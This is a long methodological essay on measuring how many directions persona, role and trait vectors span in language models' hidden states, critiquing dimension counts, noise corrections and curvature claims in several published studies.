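The angle θ alone locates a point on the curve, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. But if θ is uniformly distributed around the circle, each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1/2, and different coordinates are uncorrelated. The covariance matrix therefore has 2k eigenvalues, all equal to 1/2. With ten harmonics, the curve needs 20 principal components, its participation ratio is 20 and its 70% count is 14.

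If a property of a role, such as the character's age, moved the hidden state along such a curve, a monitor that used dot products would need 20 directions to track that one property.

Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points. Their method starts from the way space fills up. If points lie evenly along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours inside. On a flat sheet the number goes up four times, and on an m-dimensional surface it goes up 2^m times. Let Tⱼ be the distance from a point x to its j-th nearest neighbour. Their estimate at x, using k neighbours, is

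m(x) = (k − 1) / [ln(Tₖ/T₁) + ln(Tₖ/T₂) + … + ln(Tₖ/Tₖ₋₁)]

The estimate is one divided by the average log ratio of distances. In many dimensions most neighbours are almost equally far away, so the ratios are close to 1 and the estimate is high. An average log ratio of 0.05 gives an estimate of 20. Levina and Bickel average the estimates over all the points and over every k from 10 to 20. On 1,000 points from a "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space, they got 2.1.

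The estimate depends on scale. A line with a little noise looks one-dimensional from a distance and higher-dimensional up close. The number of points therefore matters too, because adding points brings neighbours closer together. In one of Levina and Bickel's simulations, 100 highly correlated points in five dimensions looked like a line, while 2,000 filled the space around it. The method also underestimates high dimensions, because it needs many points in a small region. Qwen has 463 role vectors, so 20 neighbours make up more than 4% of the collection and do not fit in a small region of persona space.

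Near-duplicates also lower the estimate. If the log ratios at a point average 0.05 over 19 neighbours, the estimate is 20. Moving one of these neighbours to half the distance of the twentieth raises the average to about 0.084 and lowers the estimate to 12. If the "fully" and "somewhat" vectors for the same role lie close together in Lu's matrix, a nearest-neighbour estimate could be well below the number of ways different roles vary.

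Estimates from real data can also be hard to interpret. Levina and Bickel estimated a dimension of 3.1 for 481 video frames of a rotating hand. They consider this reasonable because representing all the poses takes several basic images, such as front, back and profile. That argument seems to be about linear dimension. If only the angle of the hand changed, the frames would lie on a curve, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1, so noise or the size of the neighbourhoods may explain the extra two. A competing method gave 3.9 or 19.7 on the same frames, depending on the range of distances used.

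Intrinsic dimension can also be higher than a linear measure. Levina and Bickel simulated five normally distributed variables with the same correlation ρ between every pair. At ρ = 0.9, one eigenvalue is 4.6 and the other four are 0.1, so the participation ratio is only 1.2. The points still spread out in five dimensions, and the nearest-neighbour estimate dropped only when ρ was very close to 1. The estimate counts a direction that the points fill locally, even if that direction carries little variance.

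The two kinds of count can differ widely. In Xu and colleagues' data on about 2,000 personas, 200 to 500 components were needed to explain 99% of the variance, while the nearest-neighbour estimates were between 15 and 22. A strongly curved surface could produce this gap, but so could a flat cloud in about 20 dimensions with a few per cent of its variance scattered as noise over hundreds of others. Evidence for curvature therefore has to come from Xu's other tests, such as whether distances along the supposed surface predict the personas' behaviour better than straight-line distances.

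### What to report with a count

To make its count comparable with others, a paper has to give the formula as well as its name, any threshold, and whether the calculation used eigenvalues or singular values. It should say whether the researchers subtracted a default for each question, one default for everything, the mean of the roles, or some combination. If they scaled the vectors or the columns, it should also give the order of the steps. For a nearest-neighbour estimate, it should report the range of k and any principal component analysis done first.

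A dimension count should also be reported with the number of roles and the model's width. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) warn in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that all existing measures of global dimensionality are sensitive to the numbers of rows and columns of the data matrix, and that the participation ratio is highly biased in small samples. Participation ratios from 50 and 500 roles therefore aren't directly comparable, even if everything else matches.

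Publishing the eigenvalues would help even more, because readers could calculate every linear measure above from them. Readers couldn't use them to work out the effect of different centring or scaling, but they could use the inner products between the uncentred role vectors. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* already calculates the participation ratio from a matrix of inner products between centred vectors, dividing the square of the sum of the diagonal entries by the sum of all the squared entries. For the toy roles this is 1,600/1,312, or 1.22, the same as before.

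A table of inner products for 463 roles has 107,416 distinct entries, less than a twentieth of the 2,370,560 numbers in the role vectors. Anyone with the table could centre the roles, scale them, leave some out or calculate the distances for a nearest-neighbour estimate. If it included the default state as one more row, they could also change the common baseline. They would need the full vectors only to standardise the columns, see what the directions represent or compare them with directions from another study.

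## Checking the count against noise, sample size and wording

Even with the right formula, a count can be far from the true number of directions along which roles move the hidden states. Testing too few roles lowers the count, while randomness in the responses and incidental differences in wording usually raise it.

### Too few roles, or too many of one kind

After centring, n roles can vary along at most n − 1 directions, because the centred vectors sum to zero, so the last one follows from the others. Ten roles can't give a participation ratio above 9 or a 70% count above 7, whatever the model.

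The participation ratio falls short well before it reaches that limit. Chun and colleagues derived an approximate rule for the shortfall. Researchers can read every entry of a language model's hidden state, so for role vectors the rule reduces to

1 / measured ratio ≈ 1/n + 1 / true ratio

where the true ratio is the one that an unlimited supply of similar roles would give. (Their full rule has a third term for brain recordings, which cover only some of the neurons.)

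For vectors of length 1 whose mean is close to zero, the participation ratio is one divided by the average squared dot product over all pairs of roles, including each role paired with itself. If the true ratio is 50, two different roles have an average squared dot product of 1/50, or 0.020. A role's dot product with itself is 1, and with 275 roles these self-pairs make up 1/275 of all pairs. They raise the average from 0.020 to about 0.024, which lowers the ratio from 50 to 42.

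| Number of roles | True ratio 5 | True ratio 50 | True ratio 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.2 | 17 | 24 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 33 | 83 |
| 275 | 4.9 | 42 | 177 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 48 | 333 |

The rule assumes that the vectors have similar lengths and that every number in it is large, so the column for a true ratio of 5 is only a rough guide. Still, a participation ratio of 5 from 275 roles is unlikely to be low just because the researcher stopped at 275. A ratio of 24 from 25 roles gives almost no information about how many directions there are.

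Chun's team also corrected the bias by leaving out the self-pairs. Centring complicates this because each centred vector contains a little of all the others, so the full formula averages over sets of up to four different rows. The team tested the correction on hidden states from a Llama 3 base model given 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With only a tenth of the sentences, the usual participation ratio came out far too low. Its profile across layers had the right broad shape but lacked finer features that appeared in the corrected version.

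A simpler check is to plot the count against the number of roles. The researcher draws 25 roles at random many times, averages the counts, and repeats this with 50, 100, 200 and so on. If the curve is still rising when it reaches the full list, the full list's count is a lower bound. When a role has two vectors, as many do in Lu's matrices, each draw should include both or neither.

A flat curve only means that more roles of the same kind would add little. The second component Lu and colleagues found in Qwen and Llama runs from *swarm*, *hive* and *egregore* (a kind of group mind) to *teenager* and *amateur*. A list of roles without collective beings could give a flat curve and still miss most of that direction.

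Lu's team thought its low count suggested that the roles had at least captured important components of persona. That inference is weak, because a list of roles that were too similar would also give a low count. A better test is to leave out a whole category, such as the non-human roles, compute the components from the rest, and measure how much of the missing category's variance they explain. If they explain much less of it than of the variance among held-out human roles, the count depends on which categories the list covers and would probably rise if more were added.

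### How response noise adds dimensions

A model that samples its words at random writes a different answer each time, so a role vector changes from one run to the next. Suppose roles really differ along one direction, with a variance of 10, and each response adds noise with a total variance of 100, spread evenly over 275 directions, including the true one. Averaging m responses divides the noise variance by m.

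With one response per role, the true direction has a variance of 10 + 100/275, or 10.36, and each of the other 274 has 0.36. The total is 110 and the squares add up to about 143.6, so the participation ratio is 12,100/143.6, or about 84. The same calculation for larger averages, with enough roles to measure every variance accurately, gives:

| Responses averaged per role | Noise variance left | Participation ratio | 70% count |
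|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 84 | 185 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.0 | 110 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 1,200 | 0.08 | 1.02 | 1 |

The row for ten responses is the most worrying. The right answer is 1, but the participation ratio is 4, which looks plausible, and the 70% count is 110. Lu and colleagues built vectors from as few as ten responses, though many of their vectors must have used hundreds.

Results from Sampedro Mazon and colleagues give a rough estimate of the noise in real role vectors. They ran each role 30 times at temperature 1 and removed the direction common to all six roles. The average cosine similarity between two runs of the same role was then 0.87 to 0.96 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.77 to 0.86 in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the role. If the noise in two runs is independent, their cosine is roughly the share of a vector's squared length that repeats. On that assumption, sampling noise made up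 about 4% to 13% of the squared length of a single run's role-specific part in Qwen and 14% to 23% in Llama.

Each of those runs used up to 90 responses, but because the team weighted the questions unequally, they reduced noise only as much as about 50 equally weighted responses would. If responses in Lu's larger models varied as much, relative to the differences between roles, noise would make up about 1% or less of a vector built from 1,200 responses and between 17% and 60% of one built from ten. This extrapolation is crude and presumably overstates the noise, because Lu's roles include ghosts and hives and so should differ more than six occupations do. But it suggests that the vectors with few responses could add many spurious directions, and that it would be useful to publish the number of responses behind each vector.

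Repeats at temperature 0 are not useful for measuring noise. Sampedro Mazon's repeated vectors had cosines of 0.995 or more at that setting because the model wrote nearly the same text every time.

### Three ways to find the noise floor

The most direct test is to split each role's responses at random into halves A and B, average each half, compute the components from the A averages alone, and project both sets of averages onto them. For each component, the covariance between the A and B projections across all roles estimates the real variance, because the noise in A is unrelated to the noise in B. With one response in each half, the example above would give a covariance close to 10 for the first component and close to zero for the rest, even though the participation ratio of either half is about 84.

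Matching components one by one across the two halves, such as the third in A against the third in B, can reject real directions. If two components have nearly equal variances, a little noise is enough to rotate them within their plane, so neither matches its counterpart even though the plane appears in both halves. The covariance test avoids this problem.

Chun and colleagues apply the same idea directly to the participation ratio. Wherever the formula multiplies two activations from the same column, they take one from each of two trials, which is enough for independent noise to cancel on average. But whatever the two trials share, including noise, doesn't cancel, so halves with the same wordings and questions can't reveal the effects of those wordings or questions.

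Shuffling individual responses among roles estimates the spectrum that noise alone would produce, called the null spectrum. Reordering the finished role vectors wouldn't work, because the spectrum doesn't depend on the order of the rows. The researcher subtracts each role's average from its responses, shuffles what remains among the roles separately for each question, and averages again to get fake roles with no real differences. Without the subtraction, the real differences between roles would inflate the null spectrum and hide weaker components. After several hundred shuffles, a component counts as real if its eigenvalue is larger than 95% of the shuffled eigenvalues at the same rank.

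Random-matrix theory offers a null spectrum with no shuffling at all. If a matrix of n roles and p entries contains only independent noise with variance σ² in every entry, nearly all its non-zero eigenvalues fall below the Marchenko–Pastur edge:

upper edge = σ² (1 + √(p/n))²

The lower edge has a minus sign in place of the plus. For a matrix the size of Qwen's, with 463 rows and 5,120 columns, √(p/n) is 3.33, so pure noise gives eigenvalues from about 5.4σ² to 18.7σ². On a plot, these look like some strong components followed by a gradual decline, even though no direction is special. An eigenvalue above 18.7σ² suggests a real direction, but a real direction with a variance below about 3.3σ² won't push any eigenvalue past the upper edge.

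The researcher can estimate σ² for the formula by dividing the variance of responses around their role's average by the number of responses. Correlated noise is a harder problem. When a model writes a longer answer or happens to use a list, many entries in the residual stream change together, so the noise has strong directions of its own that can exceed the edge. Shuffling the responses preserves these correlations, which makes it the safer test when the individual responses are available.

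Xu and colleagues ran a Marchenko–Pastur test on their roughly 2,000 personas, but they applied it to the covariance among each persona's neighbours rather than across the whole collection. It gave 15 to 23 dimensions, always within one of their nearest-neighbour estimate for the same model and layer. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the Marchenko–Pastur edge assumes a random sample, and these neighbours were chosen for being close together. The test also measures local dimension rather than the number of straight directions the whole collection needs. The team acknowledges that using a single average vector per persona hides the variation within each persona, which is needed to estimate σ² directly.

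Lu and colleagues report their 70% counts without a split-half test, shuffled null or Marchenko–Pastur edge. Their comparison between models partly makes up for this. For each component, they measured how closely every role aligned with it, then correlated those values between models. The correlation was above 0.92 for the first component in every pair of models. Between Qwen and Llama, it was 0.89 for the second component and 0.56 for the third. Sampling noise can't explain this agreement because it is independent between models. The comparison is good evidence for the first component in every model and the second in Qwen and Llama, but it doesn't test the later components that bring Llama's count to 19.

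### Separating the role from its wording

More questions reduce sampling noise, but only more wordings reduce the effect of phrasing.

For a design like Lu's, with five wordings per role and one response to each of 240 questions under each wording, the variance between role averages splits as follows:

variance between averages = role + wording/5 + (role × question)/240 + remainder/1,200

The role × question term is the variance that arises because a role changes the state more on some questions than on others. The remainder covers sampling noise and any interaction between wording and question, and the two can't be separated with only one response per combination. If every role answers every question, centring removes the effect that the questions have on all roles alike.

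Suppose the four variances are 10, 50, 24 and 120. The total is then 10 + 10 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 20.2, and about half of it comes from the wording. Doubling the number of questions would remove only 0.1, while doubling the wordings would remove about 5. Lu's design has plenty of questions, but five wordings may not be enough.

Suppose that the role variance lies along one direction and the wording variance is spread evenly over fifty others. Leaving out the two small terms, a study with one wording per role would have one eigenvalue of 10 and fifty of 1, for a participation ratio of 24. The ratio drops to 10.9 with two wordings per role and to 3.9 with five. Most of the "persona dimensions" in the one-wording study would come from differences in phrasing.

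A study that uses several wordings for each role can subtract the part due to wording. The researcher averages the responses for each wording, then computes the covariance matrix of those averages around their role's mean, pooled over all the roles. With five wordings, each role's sum is divided by four, because estimating the mean uses one degree of freedom. One fifth of this matrix estimates what wording and the remainder together add to the covariance of the role averages. Subtracting it from that covariance leaves the role part and the small role × question term, and the eigenvalues of the difference are the corrected spectrum. In the example, one eigenvalue would be near 10 and the others near zero. Some will be slightly negative by chance, and deleting only those would bias the count upwards.

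Lu's five instructions for each role deliberately stress different sides of it, so the scatter among them reflects differences in meaning as well as wording. Counting directions after subtracting this scatter gives the number that separate roles in general, which may be smaller than the number that prompts can produce. To isolate the effect of wording, a study would need several paraphrases of each instruction.

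Xu and colleagues use only one wording per persona, as does *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, so neither can separate the effect of a persona from the effect of its wording. The second paper recomputes its participation ratio on random subsets of the personas, which tests how much the ratio depends on the choice of personas but not how much it depends on their wording.

The researcher should resample roles and wordings separately. Subsets of roles should be drawn without replacement. The usual bootstrap draws with replacement, so 275 draws from 275 roles contain only about 174 different roles, and the duplicates lower the count. To test wordings, the researcher keeps every role and picks one of its five wordings at random, then two, then three. If the count keeps falling as wordings are added, some of the counted directions reflect phrasing.

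The questions should be tested in a similar way, by splitting them into halves that differ in subject. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues compared each role's vectors from questions inside its field with those from questions outside it, matching the vectors in each set to the nearest role average from the other. The matches were correct for all six roles in Qwen and five of the six in Llama. The exception was Llama's cashier, whose vectors from outside questions were matched correctly in only 10% of the runs at temperature 0.5. The high average similarity across roles would not have revealed this.

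### Length, format, topic and self-naming

Some differences pass all the tests above but aren't what most people mean by a persona. A consistent difference in length, for example, will recur in every half and every wording.

The best remedy is to match the responses in advance, as Sampedro Mazon's team did with its shared format instruction. Where that isn't possible, the researcher can regress the activations on measured properties, such as length in tokens or the share of lines that are bullets, and compute the spectrum from the residuals. Regressing out each property removes at most one direction from the role vectors. The slopes should come from comparing longer and shorter responses within the same role, because a regression across roles would attribute to length any difference between professors and cashiers that is correlated with length, and could remove real persona differences.

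Sampedro Mazon's team compared responses within the same role and found that length correlated only weakly, between 0.10 and 0.20, with position along the direction that all six role vectors share. Length is therefore unlikely to explain that direction. The result is less informative about the differences between roles, because centring removes the shared direction.

Self-naming is harder to remove. When the same team rebuilt Llama's vectors without the self-naming responses, every run was still closest to its own role and the most similar pairs separated slightly better, so self-naming didn't create the distinctions between those roles. Excluding just the naming phrase's tokens from the average would be more precise than discarding whole responses, but later tokens could still carry the name through attention.

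Topic words are the most serious confound when the averaged tokens include the prompt. Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, find directions for a single persona by training a classifier to tell prompts with the persona instruction from prompts without it. They remove the direction the classifier uses, train a new classifier, and repeat until just before accuracy falls to chance. They average over all the input tokens, including the instruction, so a classifier can succeed by detecting the instruction's words. Their count may therefore include directions that encode vocabulary.

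The transfer tests suggest that the prompts matter. The researchers extracted the directions from maths problems, then scaled the part of the hidden state along those directions up and down to see how far the persona's behaviour changed. For a persona that uses emojis, this range of control shrank by 77% when they moved from maths problems to general instructions. For one that answers in Chinese, it shrank by only 15% on a different set of maths problems, but the loss may be smaller only because the task changed less.

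To measure the effect of topic in persona descriptions, a researcher could use control prompts that mention the same topic but assign no role. For a persona described as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora, the control could be "The user is interested in Himalayan flora". If the components of the control vectors explained most of the variance among the persona vectors, the count would mainly reflect the descriptions' topics.

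## How many directions roles, traits and personas span

Published counts of the directions that roles, traits and personas span range from below 2 to about 500. Much of that spread comes from differences in the formulas used to count directions, and the rest from differences between models and collections of prompts.

Allbert, Wiles and Grankovsky (2024) made an early map of such vectors in *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering*. They wrote system prompts for 179 traits, from *introverted* to *machiavellian*, and recorded a Llama 3 8B model's activations at layer 18 on 1,500 everyday instructions. They computed each trait's vector by subtracting the average activation without the trait prompt from the average with it, then measured how well the leading principal components could reconstruct the vectors. Each additional component improved the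 reconstruction less than the one before.

Principal component analysis sorts its components by variance, so each one explains no more variance than the one before, whatever the data. Diminishing returns are therefore not evidence of low dimensionality. Allbert and colleagues also sorted the traits into 20 clusters, but they used k-means, which returns whatever number of clusters the researcher sets. The contents of the clusters are more informative. *Shy*, *timid* and *submissive* were grouped together, as were *creative* and *creative thinker*, so a list of 179 traits can contain far fewer than 179 different tests of a model.

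Later studies give numbers:

| Study | Vectors | Measure | Centred? | Result by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 377 to 463 role vectors | 70% count | Yes | Gemma 2 27B: 4; Qwen 3 32B: 8; Llama 3.3 70B: 19 |
| Lu and colleagues | 239 or 240 trait vectors | 70% count | Presumably, as for roles | Gemma 2 27B: 4; Qwen 3 32B: 4; Llama 3.3 70B: 7 |
| Herrmann and colleagues | 8 reasoning personas | Participation ratio | No centring in the formula | Qwen2.5-14B: 3.74; DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B: 2.83; Phi-4-reasoning: 2.68; Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B: 1.85 |
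| Xu and colleagues | About 2,000 personas | Intrinsic dimension, two estimators | Makes no difference | Llama-3.1-8B: 20 to 23; Qwen2.5-7B: 17 to 20; Mistral-7B: 15 to 17 |
| Xu and colleagues | About 2,000 personas | 99% count | Yes | 200 to 500 across the three models |

### Roles and traits in three large models

Gemma's 448 centred role vectors can vary along at most 447 directions, so its count of 4 should be compared with that limit rather than with the 4,608 dimensions of its hidden states. If the role vectors varied equally along every available direction, reaching 70% of the variance would take 313 components in Gemma, 324 in Qwen and 264 in Llama. All three counts are still low by that standard, and even Llama's 19 is only about a fourteenth of 264.

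The number of components needed to reach 70% of the variance only partly determines how the variance is spread. If k components hold at least 70% of it, their squared shares add up to at least 0.49/k, so the participation ratio can't be higher than k/0.49. That limit is 8.2 for Gemma, 16.3 for Qwen and 38.8 for Llama. The ratio could also be as low as about 2 for any of the three, if the first component held nearly all of the 70%. So Llama's count is higher than Gemma's, but its participation ratio could still be lower.

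The models also differ in what their components separate, so Gemma's four directions are not simply the first four of Llama's nineteen. The second role component separates group minds from individuals in Qwen and Llama, but in Gemma it runs from *chef* and *bartender* to *synthesizer* and *theorist*, which Lu and colleagues read as informal versus systematic. Qwen's third component has *caregiver* and *counselor* opposite *hacker* and *spy*. Gemma's third has solitary occupations such as *archaeologist* opposite *teacher* and *tutor*, and it is nearly unrelated to the third component of either other model.

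Traits span fewer directions, and the models agree more closely on them. Lu and colleagues compared how traits line up along each of the first three components, and every correlation between two models was at least 0.70. The second component in Qwen and Llama runs from analytical to intuitive traits, and the third from accessible to erudite.

The lower trait counts may reflect the method more than the models. Roles differ in subject matter, so an archaeologist and a chef will mention different things, while traits such as *calm* and *methodical* mostly affect manner. Contrasting opposite prompts should also raise the signal-to-noise ratio of a trait vector. And a centred count for traits depends on which of two opposites gives the trait its name, as the reversed vectors in an earlier example showed. In Gemma, roles and traits each take four components, but the equal counts don't show that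 the directions are the same.

### The share of ordinary chat that persona space covers

The 19.4% to 33.6% of chat variance that persona space explained in the work of Lu and colleagues answers a different question from the 70% counts. The researchers took directions found from roles, u1 to uk, and measured how much ordinary chat responses vary along them:

share = (chat variance along u1 + … + chat variance along uk) / total chat variance

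The role eigenvalues don't appear in this formula. The share measures how much of the variance in everyday conversation lies along the role directions, not how many of those directions there are. Roles could vary along a single direction that accounts for 30% of that variance, or along a hundred directions that together account for 5%.

Its meaning does depend on k, and the sentence reporting the result refers only to "the components of persona space", with no number. The preceding sentence gives the 4 to 19 components that reach 70%, which makes those the natural reading, but the phrase could also cover every component. A random set of k directions in a space of d dimensions captures k/d of the variance on average, so the two readings have very different baselines:

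| Model | Leading components: k | Share by chance | All components: k | Share by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 4 | 0.09% | 447 | 9.7% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8 | 0.16% | 462 | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19 | 0.23% | 376 | 4.6% |

On the first reading, persona space captures at least 80 times as much of the chat variance as random directions would, but on the second it captures only between 2 and 7 times as much.

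Random directions are a weak baseline in either case. If a few directions carry much of the variance in a model's hidden states, most sets of averaged activations will vary along them too, whether averaged over roles or topics. A better baseline would be the share of variance captured by the first k components of the average activations for 275 topics, with no roles assigned.

The 19.4% to 33.6% also isn't the share of the chat variance caused by persona changes. A user who asks for a sonnet will probably move the hidden states towards the bard, even if the model is still answering as the Assistant. Lu and colleagues suggest that the variance outside persona space relates to content and syntax. Some of the variance inside it probably does too.

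### Eight reasoning personas

Herrmann and colleagues took their personas from Alan Schoenfeld's account of how people solve mathematical problems. The *interpreter* restates the problem, the *planner* outlines an approach, the *solver* carries it out, the *verifier* checks it and the *arbiter* commits to an answer. The other three personas are the *analyst*, *explorer* and *monitor*. The team built each persona's vector from a pair of opposite prompts, as Lu's team did for traits.

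Without centring, the participation ratio of these vectors largely restates how much they overlap. For K vectors of equal length,

participation ratio = K / [1 + (K − 1) × average squared cosine]

where the average runs over all pairs of different vectors. The average absolute cosine was 0.27 in Qwen2.5 and 0.55 in Nemotron. If every pair had exactly those cosines, the ratios would be 5.3 and 2.6. The reported values, 3.74 and 1.85, are lower because some pairs overlap much more than others, because the vectors have different lengths, or both. Across the four models, *solver* and *verifier* had an average cosine of about 0.75 in absolute value, compared with 0.18 for *interpreter* and *planner*.

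The order of the models is hard to interpret. The search for a steering layer selected layer 0 in Qwen2.5 and layer 31 in Nemotron, which are at opposite ends of their networks. If the ratios come from those layers, they may differ between the two models because they were measured at different depths.

More directions don't seem to mean better persona vectors either. The researchers had another model, Llama-3.3-70B, label each paragraph of a reasoning trace with the persona it showed. They then ranked the eight vectors by how strongly the hidden states aligned with them and scored each ranking as the reciprocal of the labelled persona's rank, so first place scores 1 and second place 0.5. Qwen2.5, which has the highest participation ratio, averaged 0.35, while a random ranking would average 0.34. Only two of the four models did better than always ranking the most common labels first. Some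 of Qwen2.5's extra dimensionality could therefore be noise or variation unrelated to the personas.

In a second experiment, Herrmann and colleagues tracked each model's hidden state along the eight persona directions while it answered 2,660 exam questions. They condensed the positions recorded on each question into 186 features and trained a classifier to predict whether the answer was right. The classifier's accuracy ranged from 61% to 81%, depending on the model. The persona directions did not clearly do better than eight random directions put through the same procedure.

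Their explanation is that the eight vectors span only a few independent dimensions, so a similar number of random directions covers much the same variance. Another possibility is that signs of a wrong answer are spread so widely through the hidden state that nearly any projection picks some up. Either way, a small set of persona directions can predict something about a model even if they are no more informative than random ones, and the classifier's accuracy would have looked impressive without the random control. Predicting which persona a paragraph shows is a fairer test of persona vectors than predicting correctness, but the vectors did poorly on that too.

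Steering the models by adding or subtracting selected persona vectors at selected paragraphs raised accuracy by 0.8 to 4.4 percentage points in three models and lowered it by 14.5 points in Phi-4-reasoning. With 504 questions per model and no significance tests, the smaller gains may be due to chance.

### Two thousand personas and the case for curvature

Xu and colleagues report the largest gap between two counts from the same data, with 15 to 23 dimensions in one count and 200 to 500 components in the other. They argue that personas lie on a curved surface.

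They also compare the estimates with the Big Five, a psychological model of human personality with five broad traits, and conclude that persona space is more complex than the traditional frameworks. They cite a 2026 paper by Liu and others, *From Five Dimensions to Many*, for the claim that personality structure in language models goes far beyond five dimensions. But finding more than five dimensions here doesn't show that five are too few for personality. Psychologists found the five factors by looking at which questionnaire answers go together across people. Xu's vectors also vary with a persona's occupation, vocabulary and favourite subjects, so a botanist and a boxer who are both conscientious extraverts should have different activations.

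The main evidence for curvature comes from behaviour. The team gave each persona 150 questions about situations such as moral dilemmas and risky choices, and measured how similarly the personas answered. They then built 10,000 triplets, each with an anchor persona, one that behaves like it and one that doesn't. A distance measure gets a triplet right if it places the similar persona closer to the anchor, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

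Several of the distances they tried separate rescaling from following the data. Rescaling makes a step count for more along a direction in which personas rarely differ. Following the data means measuring the shortest route that steps from neighbour to neighbour, instead of a straight line. The full geodesic distance uses both, and its rescaling changes from place to place.

| Distance | Rescales directions? | Follows the data? | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
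|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | No | No | 62.1% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Mahalanobis | Yes, the same everywhere | No | 64.3% | 63.9% | 63.0% |
| Geodesic without rescaling | No | Yes | 63.8% | 63.1% | 62.0% |
| Isomap | No | Yes | 65.8% | 65.1% | 64.3% |
| Full geodesic | Yes, locally | Yes | 68.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |

In Llama, agreement with behaviour rises by 6.1 points from the first row to the last. The Mahalanobis distance, which assumes a flat space, accounts for 2.2 of those points. Curvature might explain the other 3.9.

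Measuring distance along routes through the data is the component most closely tied to curvature, but on its own it gains only 1.7 points in Llama, less than flat rescaling does. Isomap also measures the shortest routes through the data, but it then arranges the points in a new space so that straight-line distances match those routes, and it gains 3.7 points. If that last step can make a difference of 2 points, a gain of similar size is weak evidence about the shape of persona space.

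The largest gains come from combining routes with local rescaling, but that combination can also help when nothing is curved. For example, seven personas could lie on a straight line, with five professionals at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and two fictional characters at 14 and 24. The Euclidean distance from the first professional to the last is 4, and from the last professional to the first fictional character it is 10. Local rescaling measures each step against the spacing around it, so every step between neighbours has roughly the same length. The first and last professionals are then four steps apart, while the character at 14 is only one or two steps from the nearest professional. If behaviour changes by about the same amount per step, the rescaled distance will predict it better than the Euclidean distance.

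Xu and colleagues measured curvature by comparing the neighbourhoods of nearby personas. Professional personas tended to have positive curvature, as on a sphere, and fictional characters negative curvature, as on a saddle. Because density could mislead them, the researchers also compared only personas from equally dense regions. The difference remained, so density alone is unlikely to explain it.

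But the measured curvature is a property of the paper's geodesic distance, which already includes the local rescaling. This is legitimate in geometry, since a flat sheet can acquire curvature if the ruler used on it changes from place to place. However, it doesn't show that the personas lie on a bent surface inside the residual stream, and only a bent surface would explain why 20 dimensions need 300 straight directions. One could test for a bent surface by running the same procedure on 2,000 points drawn from a flat, normally distributed cloud with the same covariance as the personas. If the cloud produced similar curvature values, the paper's result could be explained without a bent surface.

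Two other results would be expected if personas lay on a curved surface, but also if they lay in a flat cloud with gaps, where a straight line can pass through regions that contain no real persona. First, the geodesic's advantage over straight-line distance was 11 to 12 points for the quarter of pairs where the two distances differed most, and 1 to 1.5 points for the quarter where they differed least. Second, steering a model from one persona to another along the geodesic produced more coherent intermediate characters than steering along a straight line, and human raters scored the results 3.82 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.41 for the straight line.

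There is decent evidence that Euclidean distance is a poor guide to how similarly two personas behave, but much weaker evidence that the underlying surface is curved. Even the best distance measure gets nearly a third of the triplets wrong, although the team used only triplets in which the dissimilar persona's behaviour was at least three times as far from the anchor's as the similar persona's was.

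### How 4, 19, 23 and 300 can all be right

The same set of hidden states can give counts as far apart as these if most of its variance lies in a few directions. For example, 4 directions could carry 18% of the variance each, another 20 could carry 1.1% each, and 300 more could carry 0.02% each.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| 70% count | 4 |
| 88% count | 19 |
| 94% count | 24 |
| 99% count | 274 |
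| Nearest-neighbour estimate from 2,000 points | Roughly 15 to 20 |

The last entry is a rough calculation for normally distributed points. It is below 24 because even close neighbours are far apart in so many dimensions, and above 4 because they differ in the 20 medium directions as well as the 4 large ones. This cloud has the same kind of gap between intrinsic dimension and 99% count that Xu and colleagues found, even though it isn't curved.

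The published numbers also come from different models and prompts. The 4 for Gemma and the 19 for Llama 3.3 70B come from the same formula applied to nearly the same roles, so the difference comes from the models or from which role vectors passed the filter. The 23 is for a much smaller Llama given persona descriptions instead of roles, and is a local count of the ways a persona can differ from the ones most like it. The 300 is the typical number of components that Xu and colleagues kept.

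The first kind of count is suited to a rough map of the characters, while reproducing each persona's vector almost exactly requires the last. Many of those 300 directions probably reflect noise and details of wording.

The later components that raise the variance kept from 95% to 99% seem to add about one percentage point to the geodesic's agreement with behaviour in Llama, and the components after those seem to add nothing. Xu and colleagues found 67.1% agreement when they kept 95% of the variance, 68.2% at 99% and 68.0% at 99.5%.

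### Does a low count mean that persona space is structured?

Beckmann and Butlin base a philosophical argument partly on these counts. They ask which entity in a language model, if any, could be a mind, and they consider personas serious candidates. One of their hypotheses is that persona vectors form a space in which a model's position specifies its general dispositions. They argue that one dimension would be too few to capture the variety of characters, while a space with as many dimensions as the residual stream would have hardly any structure. They call the low dimensionality that Lu's team found "a good indicator", and conclude that the seemingly endless variety of characters is surface variation on a few dimensions. They acknowledge that the evidence is limited to one study of 275 roles in fairly small open models.

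The low count supports part of this, since a few coordinates summarise most of the differences among the roles tested. The comparison with an even spread shows that the low count isn't just a consequence of having few roles.

Inferring structure from a low number of dimensions is less secure, because a shapeless cloud of random points can also lie in four dimensions. Conversely, twenty tight, well-separated clusters, each in its own direction, would be highly organised but still span 19 dimensions after centring. A low count does rule out a space with no short description. Beckmann and Butlin accept that it doesn't show that personas are separate and countable, and they look for other evidence of that.

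These studies don't test whether 275 topics or 275 writing styles would need more than 4, 8 or 19 components. If topics or styles needed about as many, the low count would reflect how language models store averages of text in general, and wouldn't be specific to personas. The random directions in Herrmann's experiment are a small example of how easily a result that seems to be about personas can have another cause.

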